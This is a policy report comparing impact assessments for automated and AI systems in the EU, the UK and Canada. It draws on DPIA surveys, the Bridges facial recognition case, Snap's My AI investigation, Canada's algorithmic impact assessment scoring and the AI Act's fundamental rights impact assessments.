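The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators and replaced the Working Party in 2018, published a common DPIA template in April 2026. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) says that using the template is voluntary, and it invited comments until 9 June. National authorities are then supposed to adopt the template as their only one or make their own compatible with it, so it may become the normal form of a DPIA in the EU.

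The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) tells controllers to state whether, and how far, they intend to publish the DPIA or share it outside the organisation, but a controller can answer that it will publish nothing. The explainer says that publishing "may be a good practice" but that sensitive information, for example about security, should be left out.

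In the consultation part of the form, the controller reports the opinions, conclusions and recommendations of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", and explains how they took part or why their participation was inappropriate or impossible. The form therefore includes a field for the reasons that WP248 advised controllers to record. Staff can ignore guidance more easily than a blank field, so some organisations may at least have to consider whether to consult.

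The template is weaker on what follows consultation. The controller must outline how it responded to the data protection officer's advice, but the explainer has no matching item for the views of data subjects. WP248 had called for controllers to record their reasons for deciding against those views. At the end, the controller chooses whether to abandon the project, consult the regulator, go ahead, or go ahead with conditions, but it does not have to explain that choice.

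d.pia.lab, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked the Board to go further. In its response to the consultation, d.pia.lab (2026) called for more systematic involvement of data subjects throughout the assessment, and for the Board to encourage organisations to publish their results and to create public repositories of them. It welcomed the template's focus on the perspective of data subjects, which is a real improvement. Controllers have to describe the harms that would occur even if "everything works exactly as designed", separately from those that follow a leak, a bug or an attack. In the welfare office, the 900 needless delays for households with irregular earnings belong in that section, and an assessment concerned only with hackers would miss them.

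### Attempts at reform

Neither the EU nor the UK had changed the core duties by December 2026, though both had considered it. In the UK, the previous Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have replaced DPIAs with a shorter assessment, dropped the duty to seek data subjects' views and made consulting the regulator optional. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, loosened the restrictions on automated decisions but left the duties in Articles 35 and 36 essentially unchanged. UK organisations may therefore automate more decisions than before without any new duty to consult people about them or tell the regulator.

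In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would require the EDPB to draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, together with a template and a methodology. The legal news site Lexgo explains that these lists would replace the current, differing national lists. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor support common lists but object to giving the Commission power over their content. The proposal would not change the paragraph on consultation or add a duty to publish DPIAs.

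Other parts of the package could still affect DPIAs indirectly. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposes a proposed exemption from the duty to inform people when an organisation collects their data. Some organisations whose activity is "not data-intensive" would no longer have to give people this information if they could reasonably assume that people already had the basic facts. The exemption would not apply if the processing was likely to be high-risk within the meaning of Article 35. An organisation that underrated its risks could therefore skip both the DPIA and the notice, making the mistake even harder for the people affected to discover.

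The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would fall outside the GDPR for any organisation that could not itself identify the person. Such an organisation would not have needed a DPIA for that information. The member states rejected this change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's negotiating position keeps the existing definition. The Council of the EU announced that position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The member states must still negotiate with the European Parliament before anything becomes law.

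### What organisations do in practice

The best evidence comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions. These institutions follow a separate regulation whose DPIA rules closely match Articles 35 and 36. When the EDPS surveyed them in 2020, they had finalised only 17 DPIAs. It surveyed them again in 2024, this time collecting the DPIAs themselves. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports that the regulator sent a questionnaire to 72 institutions and requested the last two DPIAs that each had decided not to submit for prior consultation, or the last ten from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. The EDPS could have received 168 documents but received 79, partly because 31 institutions had none to send.

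*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller survey, by researchers in Norway, Germany and Sweden, that covers organisations in general. The survey asked people who had taken part in DPIAs mostly multiple-choice questions and received 29 usable responses in March and April 2025. The researchers recruited respondents by email and social media, largely through professional networks. More than a third of the respondents were data protection officers, and 62% worked in organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

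| | EU institutions (García Sánchez) | Other organisations (Hansen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 79 DPIAs and a questionnaire to 72 institutions | Answers from 29 practitioners |
| Consultation | 3 of 79 DPIAs recorded that data subjects' representatives gave their views | 17% (5 respondents) included such representatives in the process |
| Publication | 8 institutions had a policy of publishing | 7% (2 respondents) published; 41% (12) shared results on request |

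The two consultation figures measure different things. The EDPS looked for written records, so an institution that talked to staff representatives without recording it would count as not having consulted. The practitioners described their organisations' usual practice, and nobody checked their answers. Hansen and colleagues also suspect that their respondents care more about data protection than the average employee does. The true rate outside the EU institutions could easily be lower than 17%, but any estimate from 29 answers is rough.

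Because few DPIAs are published, organisations can rarely learn from one another's. In the same survey, 59% of respondents named lack of time as one of their main difficulties, and 41% used other DPIAs, probably mostly their own organisation's, to find suitable safeguards. The researchers suggest an open repository of DPIAs.

In 37 of the 79 assessments in the EDPS documents, the institution failed to assess the risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms, which is the central purpose of a DPIA. Many concentrated on information security, and their templates often left little room for anything else. Some gave numerical scores without explaining them, and others identified risks and then ignored them. One referred to "possible measures" without naming any. García Sánchez also reports "lots of box-ticking", as one would expect from Selbst's argument about paperwork, but adds that checklists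 worked best when staff had to justify each tick. By contrast, over half of the practitioners who answered Hansen and colleagues' questions rated their own DPIAs as good or very good, and only one called them poor.

These defects also matter for prior consultation under Article 36. Several EU institutions told the EDPS that they had never requested it because their safeguards always reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The EDPS had expected few requests, but more than it received. If nearly half of the assessments did not properly examine the risks to people's rights, the institutions that wrote them were poorly placed to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The EDPS asked only for DPIAs that institutions had decided not to submit for prior consultation, and better screening might have led them to submit some of these.

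Some institutions relied on contractors to write their DPIAs, but this did not seem to help, as none of the best practices that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) identified came from an outsourced DPIA. The EDPS also warned controllers against simply copying material from their software suppliers.

There is very little data beyond these surveys. No official total appears to exist for the DPIAs that organisations in the EU or the UK have completed or published. Such a total would be difficult to produce because Article 35 does not require organisations to register their assessments or routinely file them. No large study seems to have used freedom-of-information requests to ask a representative sample of public bodies for their DPIAs and recorded how many released them. Nobody can therefore say what share of DPIAs an outsider could read, or how often consultation has changed a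 project.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Three episodes in the UK show what can happen when someone outside an organisation examines its DPIA. The best known began when Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Cameras scanned passing faces, and software compared them with a watchlist of wanted people and others of interest to the police. Bridges said the cameras had captured him twice, while he was shopping in central Cardiff in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The force estimated that it may have scanned about 500,000 faces during its trial.

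South Wales Police had written a DPIA for its use of facial recognition cameras, and a lower court found it adequate in 2019. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The judges held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that because the DPIA treated the interference with privacy as lawful, it failed to assess the risks properly or cover the measures needed to address them.

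Bridges brought the case with support from the campaign group Liberty, and the Information Commissioner, who heads the UK's data protection regulator, intervened to criticise the assessment. They could examine it in detail because the force relied on it as evidence in court. A passer-by with the same suspicion but no lawyers would have found this much harder.

The ruling is a weaker precedent on the quality of DPIAs than its fame suggests. The court called the DPIA's failure an "inevitable consequence" of the flaws in the force's legal framework, so it might have accepted a thin assessment of a lawful system. The case also fell under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers law enforcement and, unlike Article 35, contains no duty to seek data subjects' views. Another part of the judgment may matter more for buyers of AI. The force had never properly checked whether the software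 performed worse for women or people from ethnic minorities, and the supplier would not disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court held that the supplier's refusal did not release the force from its equality duty.

South Wales Police did not appeal. It revised its policies and later resumed using live facial recognition. In 2022 the College of Policing issued national guidance on watchlists and locations. The challenge made the force justify and limit its use of the technology, which is roughly what a good DPIA should have done in 2017.

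### Contact tracing without an assessment

England's coronavirus contact-tracing programme, NHS Test and Trace, started on 28 May 2020. Its staff collected names, dates of birth and contact details from people who had tested positive, and information about whom they had met. Article 35 requires a DPIA for large-scale use of health data such as this.

The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group asked to see the assessment and threatened legal action. In July the government's lawyers admitted in a letter that the programme as a whole had started without one, so the request was enough to expose the fault. The health department said there was no evidence that anyone had used the data unlawfully, and it promised to complete the missing work. During the dispute, the government also cut the planned retention period for some of the data from 20 years to eight.

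The GDPR doesn't require a perfect DPIA before an emergency programme begins, and under WP248 controllers should start the assessment early and revise it as they go. The government could fairly argue that a few weeks' delay in tracing infections might have led to deaths, but a short DPIA written in a few days would at least have made someone justify keeping the data for 20 years. The regulator had been advising the government informally during this period and took no formal action to stop the programme, so it was a campaign group's letter that prompted the public admission.

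A separate project that spring suggests that publishing a DPIA allows outsiders to scrutinise it without a lawsuit or a regulator's powers. NHSX, the health service's technology unit, published a DPIA for the contact-tracing app it was testing on the Isle of Wight. Within days Michael Veale, a scholar of data protection law at University College London, published a detailed critique that disputed, among other things, the claim that the data were anonymous.

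### Snap's chatbot

The third episode concerned a private company, to which freedom-of-information law did not apply. In early 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to Snapchat, its messaging service, which is popular with teenagers. Snap had carried out a DPIA before the launch. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation in June 2023 and obtained Snap's assessments.

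In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of generative AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. It warned that it might stop Snap from offering My AI in the UK until the company had adequately assessed those risks. Snap wrote a fifth version of its assessment in November. In May 2024 the ICO concluded that the fifth version complied with Article 35, though the first four had not, and it closed the case without a fine or an enforcement notice. It said the investigation had led Snap to review the risks more thoroughly and to show that it had put suitable protections in place.

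This is the clearest of the three cases of an outside check improving a DPIA, because the regulator read successive drafts and had a credible threat. But the improvement came late. Article 35 requires the assessment before processing starts, and by the time Snap had an adequate one, the public, including many children, had been using the chatbot for months. Snap received no formal penalty for that period, so another company might conclude that it can launch first and complete its assessment if the regulator contacts it.

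The ICO published its decision, so other companies could learn what it expected on matters such as necessity and the risks to children. Parents could read the ICO's account of Snap's assessments but had no right to see the assessments themselves.

### Parliament's verdict in 2026

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether UK law could deal with such systems in general. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, found that people often do not know that an organisation is using AI in a way that affects them, and that the systems are so opaque that it is hard to see why they produce their results. Someone in that position is unlikely to ask for a DPIA. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights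 risks* (2026) that the aim was for individuals to "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect" them.

The committee described the legal landscape for regulators as "patchy and confused". Many bodies deal with some of the harms from AI, but none coordinates the work, which leaves gaps where people are harmed and cannot get redress. The report considers the limits on what regulators can do, including their resources and technical expertise. William Malcolm of the ICO had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the office regulates the "whole economy", from the training of models to health apps on a phone, and so has to choose where to look to have the most effect. With that remit, the ICO can read only a small fraction of the country's DPIAs, so most organisations can expect that it will never read theirs.

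The committee also criticised powerful developers for passing liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. DPIAs have a similar weakness, because the welfare office must write the assessment but the vendor knows how the software works. WP248 says that a supplier should share useful information and may provide its own DPIA to help the buyer, but the buyer remains responsible for the result. South Wales Police had this problem when its supplier kept the training data confidential.

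The committee called for an AI Bill and a new AI regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. The committee also considered prior approval for high-risk activities. Depending on who decided which activities were high-risk, this could close the gap in Article 36 that lets an organisation avoid consulting the regulator by giving itself a low enough risk score.

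The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and academics urged the prime minister to act.

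## Canada's published algorithmic impact assessments

Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) and publish the results before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The GDPR leaves publishing impact assessments optional. The Canadian rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that sets management rules for the civil service, and the secretariat is its staff. The directive therefore applies within the federal government, not to companies, provinces or cities.

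The directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an archived copy of the 2023 text. The government tightened the publication rules in April 2023, and departments must now release both the AIA and the findings of an expert review before a system launches, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The same amendments extended the directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and security screening.

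### Which systems need an assessment

The directive covers systems that make or support an "administrative decision", meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Granting a permit, refusing a benefit and opening an investigation into someone's conduct all count. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, the directive applies to about 97 institutions.

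This test is broad. It can cover systems that don't use AI, since a set of fixed rules can also replace an official's judgement. It also covers programs that only help an officer decide, by scoring a client, recommending an outcome or summarising a file. If the imaginary welfare office were a federal department, it would need an AIA for its error-scoring software even though staff carry out the checks.

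The directive also has many exclusions. It does not cover systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020, unless they have since changed them significantly, for example by using them on a different group of people. It excludes programs that only do arithmetic or apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes spam filters, chatbots that direct people to government websites and experiments that affect no real clients, but it does cover pilots that contribute to real decisions.

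Some exclusions don't depend on how much harm a system could cause. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute. National security systems are also exempt, though the secretariat asks departments to follow as many requirements as they safely can. Departments may also apply to a government review board for an exception to a particular requirement.

### Two completions and four levels

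The AIA is an online questionnaire. As the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains, a department should complete it at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. The department then publishes the second version, in English and French, on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

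Departments have to publish only the final results. The first assessment is done early mainly so that the department can change the design in response, but readers usually can't tell whether it did.

The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels. Level I means little or no impact, with effects that are brief and easy to reverse. At Level IV, the effects are very serious and often permanent. The table shows some of each level's requirements under the 2023 version of the directive.

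| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Must a human make the final decision? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special approval before use | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the senior official who runs a department. Only Level IV systems need permission from outside the department to launch, so the way the questionnaire is scored is important.

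### How a department can score its way down a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department is doing to control the risk.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** |
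| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a "raw impact score". If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score stands. In practice, the threshold is 62 of the 77 mitigation points.

Suppose the welfare office's software has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum of 169, which puts it in Level III. The office has consulted nobody, so it gets none of the 10 consultation points, but it has done everything else on the list. Its mitigation score is therefore 67 out of 77, or 87%, which earns a 15% deduction from the raw score. The score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which puts the software in Level II.

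The level appears to come from the reduced score, although the secretariat never says so outright. It calls the reduced figure the "current score", and the deduction would serve no purpose if it had no effect on the level. The secretariat also warns in its guidance that putting the required safeguards in place does not change a project's level. This is consistent with the level coming from the reduced score, because the warning concerns safeguards that a department adds after receiving its level. The department can still change the level by completing a new AIA with updated information.

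When a system drops from Level III to Level II, the 2023 requirements no longer call for a human to make the final decision or for the deputy head to approve the system. Raw scores from about 87 to 99 can drop this way. Raw scores from about 129 to 149 can drop from Level IV to Level III, which removes the need for the Treasury Board's approval and for a second expert.

Skipping consultation does make the target harder to reach, because the office then needs 62 of the remaining 67 points, rather than the 52 it would need with full marks for consultation. A department with patchy safeguards therefore has some incentive to consult, but one that has already reached 62 points by other means gains nothing more by consulting. This seems backwards for a system with serious effects, since the office cannot learn about the cleaner whose agency pays her late from audit trails and clean data.

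The weights on the risk side are also odd. Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about the impact on people. A system that scored the maximum for the decision and its impact, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would have quite that profile, but the example shows that the level depends on much more than how badly a decision could hurt someone.

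The instruction for uncertain answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is sensibly cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions the lowest score can understate the risk, so a team that knows little about its vendor's software may receive a lower impact level than one that has investigated it thoroughly.

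### Consultation and peer review

Some consultation is compulsory whatever the score. Every department must involve its legal services unit from the concept stage, before it builds or buys anything. The secretariat also tells departments to consult their privacy office and their specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for examining how a policy affects different groups. These are all government staff, and the compulsory list does not include applicants, tenants' groups or anyone else the decisions affect.

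In the questionnaire, a department must state which outside parties it consulted and at what stage, whether they raised concerns, and how it will deal with their feedback. Because the answers are public, readers can at least see when a department consulted no one, which they usually cannot do when a DPIA is unpublished.

Systems at Level II or above also need a peer review, the directive's main outside check. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer may come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a company, and normally needs at least five years of relevant experience. The reviewer first checks the AIA answers against the supporting documents to confirm the impact level. If the answers look wrong, the review should pause until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The reviewer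 then examines matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and security, and writes a report with recommendations. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

Before launch, the department publishes either the full report or a plain-language summary. It must prepare a response for the senior official in charge of the programme but is only encouraged to publish it. A reader may therefore learn that an expert found a major problem without learning whether anyone fixed it.

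On the scale in the first section, these reviews fall between reading the assessment and examining the system. The secretariat wants reviewers to have access to the model "where possible" but doesn't expect them to reproduce its results. The department chooses the reviewer and often pays the fee, so Selbst's worry about assessors who depend on the people they assess applies. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that reviewers should disclose, and it warns departments against reviewing each other's work as a mutual favour. It recommends, but does not require, including people from affected groups where possible.

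The directive is stronger on access to vendors' software. Under the 2023 text, a department that uses proprietary software must retain the government's right both to test it for an audit, investigation or court case and to let outsiders audit it. South Wales Police had no such right when its supplier refused to disclose the training data for its facial recognition software. A Canadian department that follows the directive should have secured that right in its contract.

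### What the fourth review changed

The government reviews the directive every two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out the fourth round of changes, proposed in autumn 2024. The government took comments until 8 January 2025 and planned to publish a new text in late spring, according to the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

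The most important proposals dealt with compliance. A senior official would have to approve each AIA before publication. The same official would approve a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements and send it to the secretariat before launch. The secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries. Before these proposals, the secretariat had no routine way to learn that a department had skipped an assessment.

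Other proposals would help departments notice harm after launch by requiring them to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct faults. The AIA would include new questions about whether clients, journalists or auditors had already complained about the existing service. The review also proposed listing unacceptable uses, such as inferring people's emotions to judge their skills without human oversight, and ending the exclusion of independent bodies such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. But it would drop the duty to release source code that the government owns.

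The government adopted at least some of these proposals. In its May 2026 guidance, the secretariat tells departments to "review, approve and update" their published AIAs. In the 2023 text, they were asked only to review and update them. The guidance also refers to a second reporting requirement, with the same clause number that the proposals gave the compliance summary, so the government probably adopted the summary too. None of the proposals would have required departments to consult the people affected.

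### How many assessments are public

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools that researchers found in government, or about 12, had a public assessment. The finding comes from Tracking Automated Government, a register from the Starling Centre at Western University in Ontario.

Some of the other 96% of tools may not need an assessment, because the directive's scope rules exclude older systems, internal tools that make no decisions about people, and entire institutions such as the tax agency. The 4% is therefore not a compliance rate. Calculating one would require determining which of the 303 tools the directive covers.

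Departments have published assessments for some sensitive systems. For example, the Open Government Portal has the border agency's November 2024 AIA for a smartphone app with facial recognition used in its Remote Reporting programme.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has done more than most departments to show its reasoning. *Uses of technology across the department* lists IRCC's tools and the status of each tool's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). Of nine systems that automate part of a decision, eight have a completed AIA, and the ninth is older than the requirement. Of the nine tools that sort applications and assign them to officers, four have a completed AIA, and IRCC marks another four as "not required".

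IRCC treats these four tools as exempt because, it says, they do not make or recommend a decision. This is debatable, since one of them sorts study permit applications and all four use rules that officers wrote. According to the secretariat's scope guide, a system may be covered if it relies on criteria that people developed using their experience and judgement, and the directive applies to support at any point in the decision process. The tools might still be exempt for another reason, such as their age, but the department decided this itself, and the published list gives readers too little information to check its decision.

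### The AI register

In November 2025 the government published its first AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 federal organisations. Like the Dutch algorithm register (covered in the next section), it briefly describes each system, including its purpose, main users, developer, data sources and whether it is in use yet. The register is much broader than the collection of AIAs because it includes systems that make no decisions about people.

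In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and colleagues analysed the whole register. They counted entries by organisation, status, developer and use of personal information. They then coded the written descriptions using a framework that separates three aspects of public-sector algorithms: the technology, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion left to staff. They also looked for what the entries left out.

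About 44% of the systems were in development and 39%, or roughly 160, were in use. Some 86% were meant for government employees. While 21% used personal information, another 24% of entries did not specify their data. Microsoft had supplied 46 of the systems. The descriptions mostly stressed speed and efficiency, and rarely explained how staff learn to use a system or what they should do when it makes a mistake. Many never mentioned that the system could be wrong.

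A tool for employees can have large effects on other people, so the 86% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The border agency's officers, for instance, use Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk, and a traveller bears the consequences of a false match. The system draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other in the register. The researchers found almost nothing in the entry about how officers check the flags before acting on them.

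*Bureaucratic Silences* also reports that few of the listed systems had a completed AIA, but gives no number. Like the 4% figure, this is weak evidence about compliance. Systems in development do not yet need a final AIA, and many of those in use are translation tools, chatbots for staff or legal search engines. Some, such as the tax agency's system for detecting suspicious transactions, belong to exempt institutions. The researchers did not try to determine how many of the 409 systems fall under the directive.

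Their broader argument is that the register presents AI as reliable office equipment instead of something people might want to contest. The coding behind this argument is interpretive. One researcher did the initial coding, the others discussed and refined it, and the team chose not to measure agreement between independent coders. Some omissions are also to be expected in a form with a few short fields. A brief register entry can still be useful if it leads the reader to something fuller, which makes the lack of completed AIAs a more serious defect.

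The register's most telling omission is Chinook, one of the most disputed systems in the federal government. IRCC has used it since 2018 to condense visa applications into a spreadsheet so that officers can decide more quickly, and immigration lawyers have complained that the refusals it helps to produce are generic. The researchers could not find Chinook in the register under that name, perhaps because IRCC maintains that the tool is not AI. However, the directive's requirements do not depend on whether a tool is AI, and IRCC's list describes an AIA as "in progress" for a tool that consolidates application information into one spreadsheet, which fits Chinook.

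### The visa triage system

A second IRCC system has a published assessment and an outside study of it. Visitors from many countries need a temporary resident visa to enter Canada, and the department receives more applications than its officers can easily handle. In 2018 it began a pilot that used data analysis to sort online applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. It later extended the system to all visa applications from outside Canada, and published the AIA on 21 January 2022. This was only the second AIA it had published, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee.

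*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the AIA and the expert review published with it. The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically approves eligibility for some routine ones. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers matters such as security, and makes the final decision. The system never refuses anyone. Officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis, so that these cannot sway their judgement.

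The assessment puts the system in Level II. It rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system can only approve eligibility, never deny it. It lists academics, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner and immigration lawyers among those consulted. The lawyers would know many of the problems applicants face, but the study does not mention any consultation with applicants.

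The AIA describes what kind of decision the system makes and where humans are involved, but gives much less detail about how the sorting works. Das and colleagues found little on which facts about an applicant the system uses, how it defines the tiers or how a tier affects the handling of an application. The department reports that it has documented processes for testing for bias, resolving data problems and recording when staff override the system, but it repeatedly notes that the documents are not public. The lack of detail is partly due to the questionnaire, in which only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

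In its expert review, the National Research Council, a federal research body, identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The reviewers praised its clarity but suggested that IRCC also try more complex methods. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This is a rare case in which outside readers can see a recommendation, the department's response and the reason for it.

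But the review dates from 2018, before the directive existed. According to the portal entry, reproduced in IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the review does not cover everything the directive requires. A copy of the entry from April 2026 still lists no later review. The reviewers also concentrated on the modelling method and paid little attention to how officers use the results. A review from the system's pilot year is probably not much of a check on the version that now sorts applications from around the world.

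### What visa applicants wanted to know

*Is This Not Enough?* compares the official account with applicants' experience, using 3,227 posts from five Reddit discussion groups about Canadian immigration, dated June 2021 to September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, three of which were specifically about visitor visas. The researchers then read the posts on those three topics, roughly 160 posts or about 5% of the collection.

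Many people wanted to know why an officer had refused their application. One post was about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay, but the officer refused the application, citing insufficient assets among other reasons. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up or whether a family should apply together. People also compared waiting times, and one reported that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Some were waiting for a parent to arrive before a child was born, and others worried about losing a job offer.

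The researchers describe three gaps between the AIA and applicants' experiences. Experts can interpret the system, but applicants can't tell what counts in their favour. The department describes a uniform procedure, while applicants believe their nationality and place of application affect the outcome. The AIA treats the system's effects as small and reversible, although waiting a few extra months can mean missing a wedding or a birth.

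These posts are weak evidence about the triage system. The people who wrote them did not know whether it had affected their applications, and officers make every refusal, so the transit visa case may have had nothing to do with an algorithm. Long waits could come from a staff shortage. The researchers treat the posts as accounts of particular experiences and do not claim that they represent applicants in general.

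The point about waiting still holds despite these objections, because the system sorts applications. If it automatically approved the eligibility of 60% of applicants from one country and 20% from another, it would refuse nobody, but a much larger share of the second group would go into the slower queue. Those people might still benefit if the approvals freed officers to work on harder cases. Checking this would require waiting times by country from before and after the system was introduced. The AIA includes no such figures, according to the study, and its discussion of bias deals more with gender than with nationality or wealth.

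If the department had consulted applicants, they would probably have asked about delay first, and the department could then have measured it. A rating of "little to no impact" on rights may be fair if the only question is who gets refused, but it doesn't account for delay, which applicants mention repeatedly.

### Who enforces the directive

In each department, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official named by the deputy head, must make sure that the AIA is complete and public. The Office of the Chief Information Officer, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintains the questionnaire, helps departments interpret the questions and guides them through publication. This makes it easier for departments to ask for help, but the office that advises them also oversees their compliance.

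The directive sets no fixed penalty. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board may respond to a breach with any measure that it considers appropriate and that the Financial Administration Act allows. A separate compliance framework lists the possible consequences for institutions and individual officials. The fourth review proposed deleting this passage from the directive because the policy it falls under already includes the same provisions, so the powers would remain.

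In Bovens's terms, the department is the actor and the secretariat is the forum. This is better than the arrangement for American privacy assessments described in the first section, where each agency approves its own work. But the department and the secretariat belong to the same government, and ministers who want a backlog of visa applications cleared may be reluctant to punish a department for automating too quickly. Affected people have little standing. Departments must tell them how to challenge a decision, but the directive gives them no procedure for complaining that an assessment is missing or wrong.

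A missing assessment is also hard to notice, because the portal shows only those that departments have published. The AI register could help if each entry had to link to an AIA or explain why none was needed, as IRCC's list mostly does. The secretariat and journalists could then find the gaps quickly.

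## Fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act and the Netherlands

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty does not apply until 2 December 2027, but the Netherlands offers an early indication of how it might work. Dutch public bodies have had a similar assessment since 2021 and describe some of their algorithms in a public register.

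### Who must assess, and what they must cover

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), rather than the provider that developed it. These rights include equal treatment, free expression, the right to a fair trial and the rights of the child, as well as data protection.

The Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk, including hiring, policing, border control and decisions about public benefits. It requires a FRIA only from deployers that are public bodies or private organisations providing public services, and from those that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. The imaginary welfare office would probably need a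 FRIA for its error-scoring software. A private company that uses AI to reject job applicants would not need one, although its software is also high-risk.

A FRIA has six parts. The welfare office would describe how staff use the score in their work, and how long and how often they will use it. It would list the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to each. The 900 needless delays for households with irregular earnings should appear among these risks. The office would also explain how staff oversee the software and what it will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible and how applicants can complain.

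The last part concerns measures for when a risk has already materialised, so an office could answer it by promising back payments to tenants whose rent was late, without considering how to prevent the delays. The list also does not require the office to assess whether it needs the software at all, which a DPIA does require. The provider of a high-risk system has separate duties to reduce risks in its design, but is unlikely to know that one office's form asks for the wrong month's income.

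The duty applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the information if it considers that something has changed. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider. This could save a small town a lot of work, but the town could end up relying on the vendor's description of its residents. The European Data Protection Supervisor has already warned EU institutions against copying suppliers' material into their DPIAs.

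### What the regulator receives

Once the FRIA is complete, the deployer must use a standard form to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Deployers are exempt from this requirement if an authority has allowed the system onto the market urgently, for example for public security.

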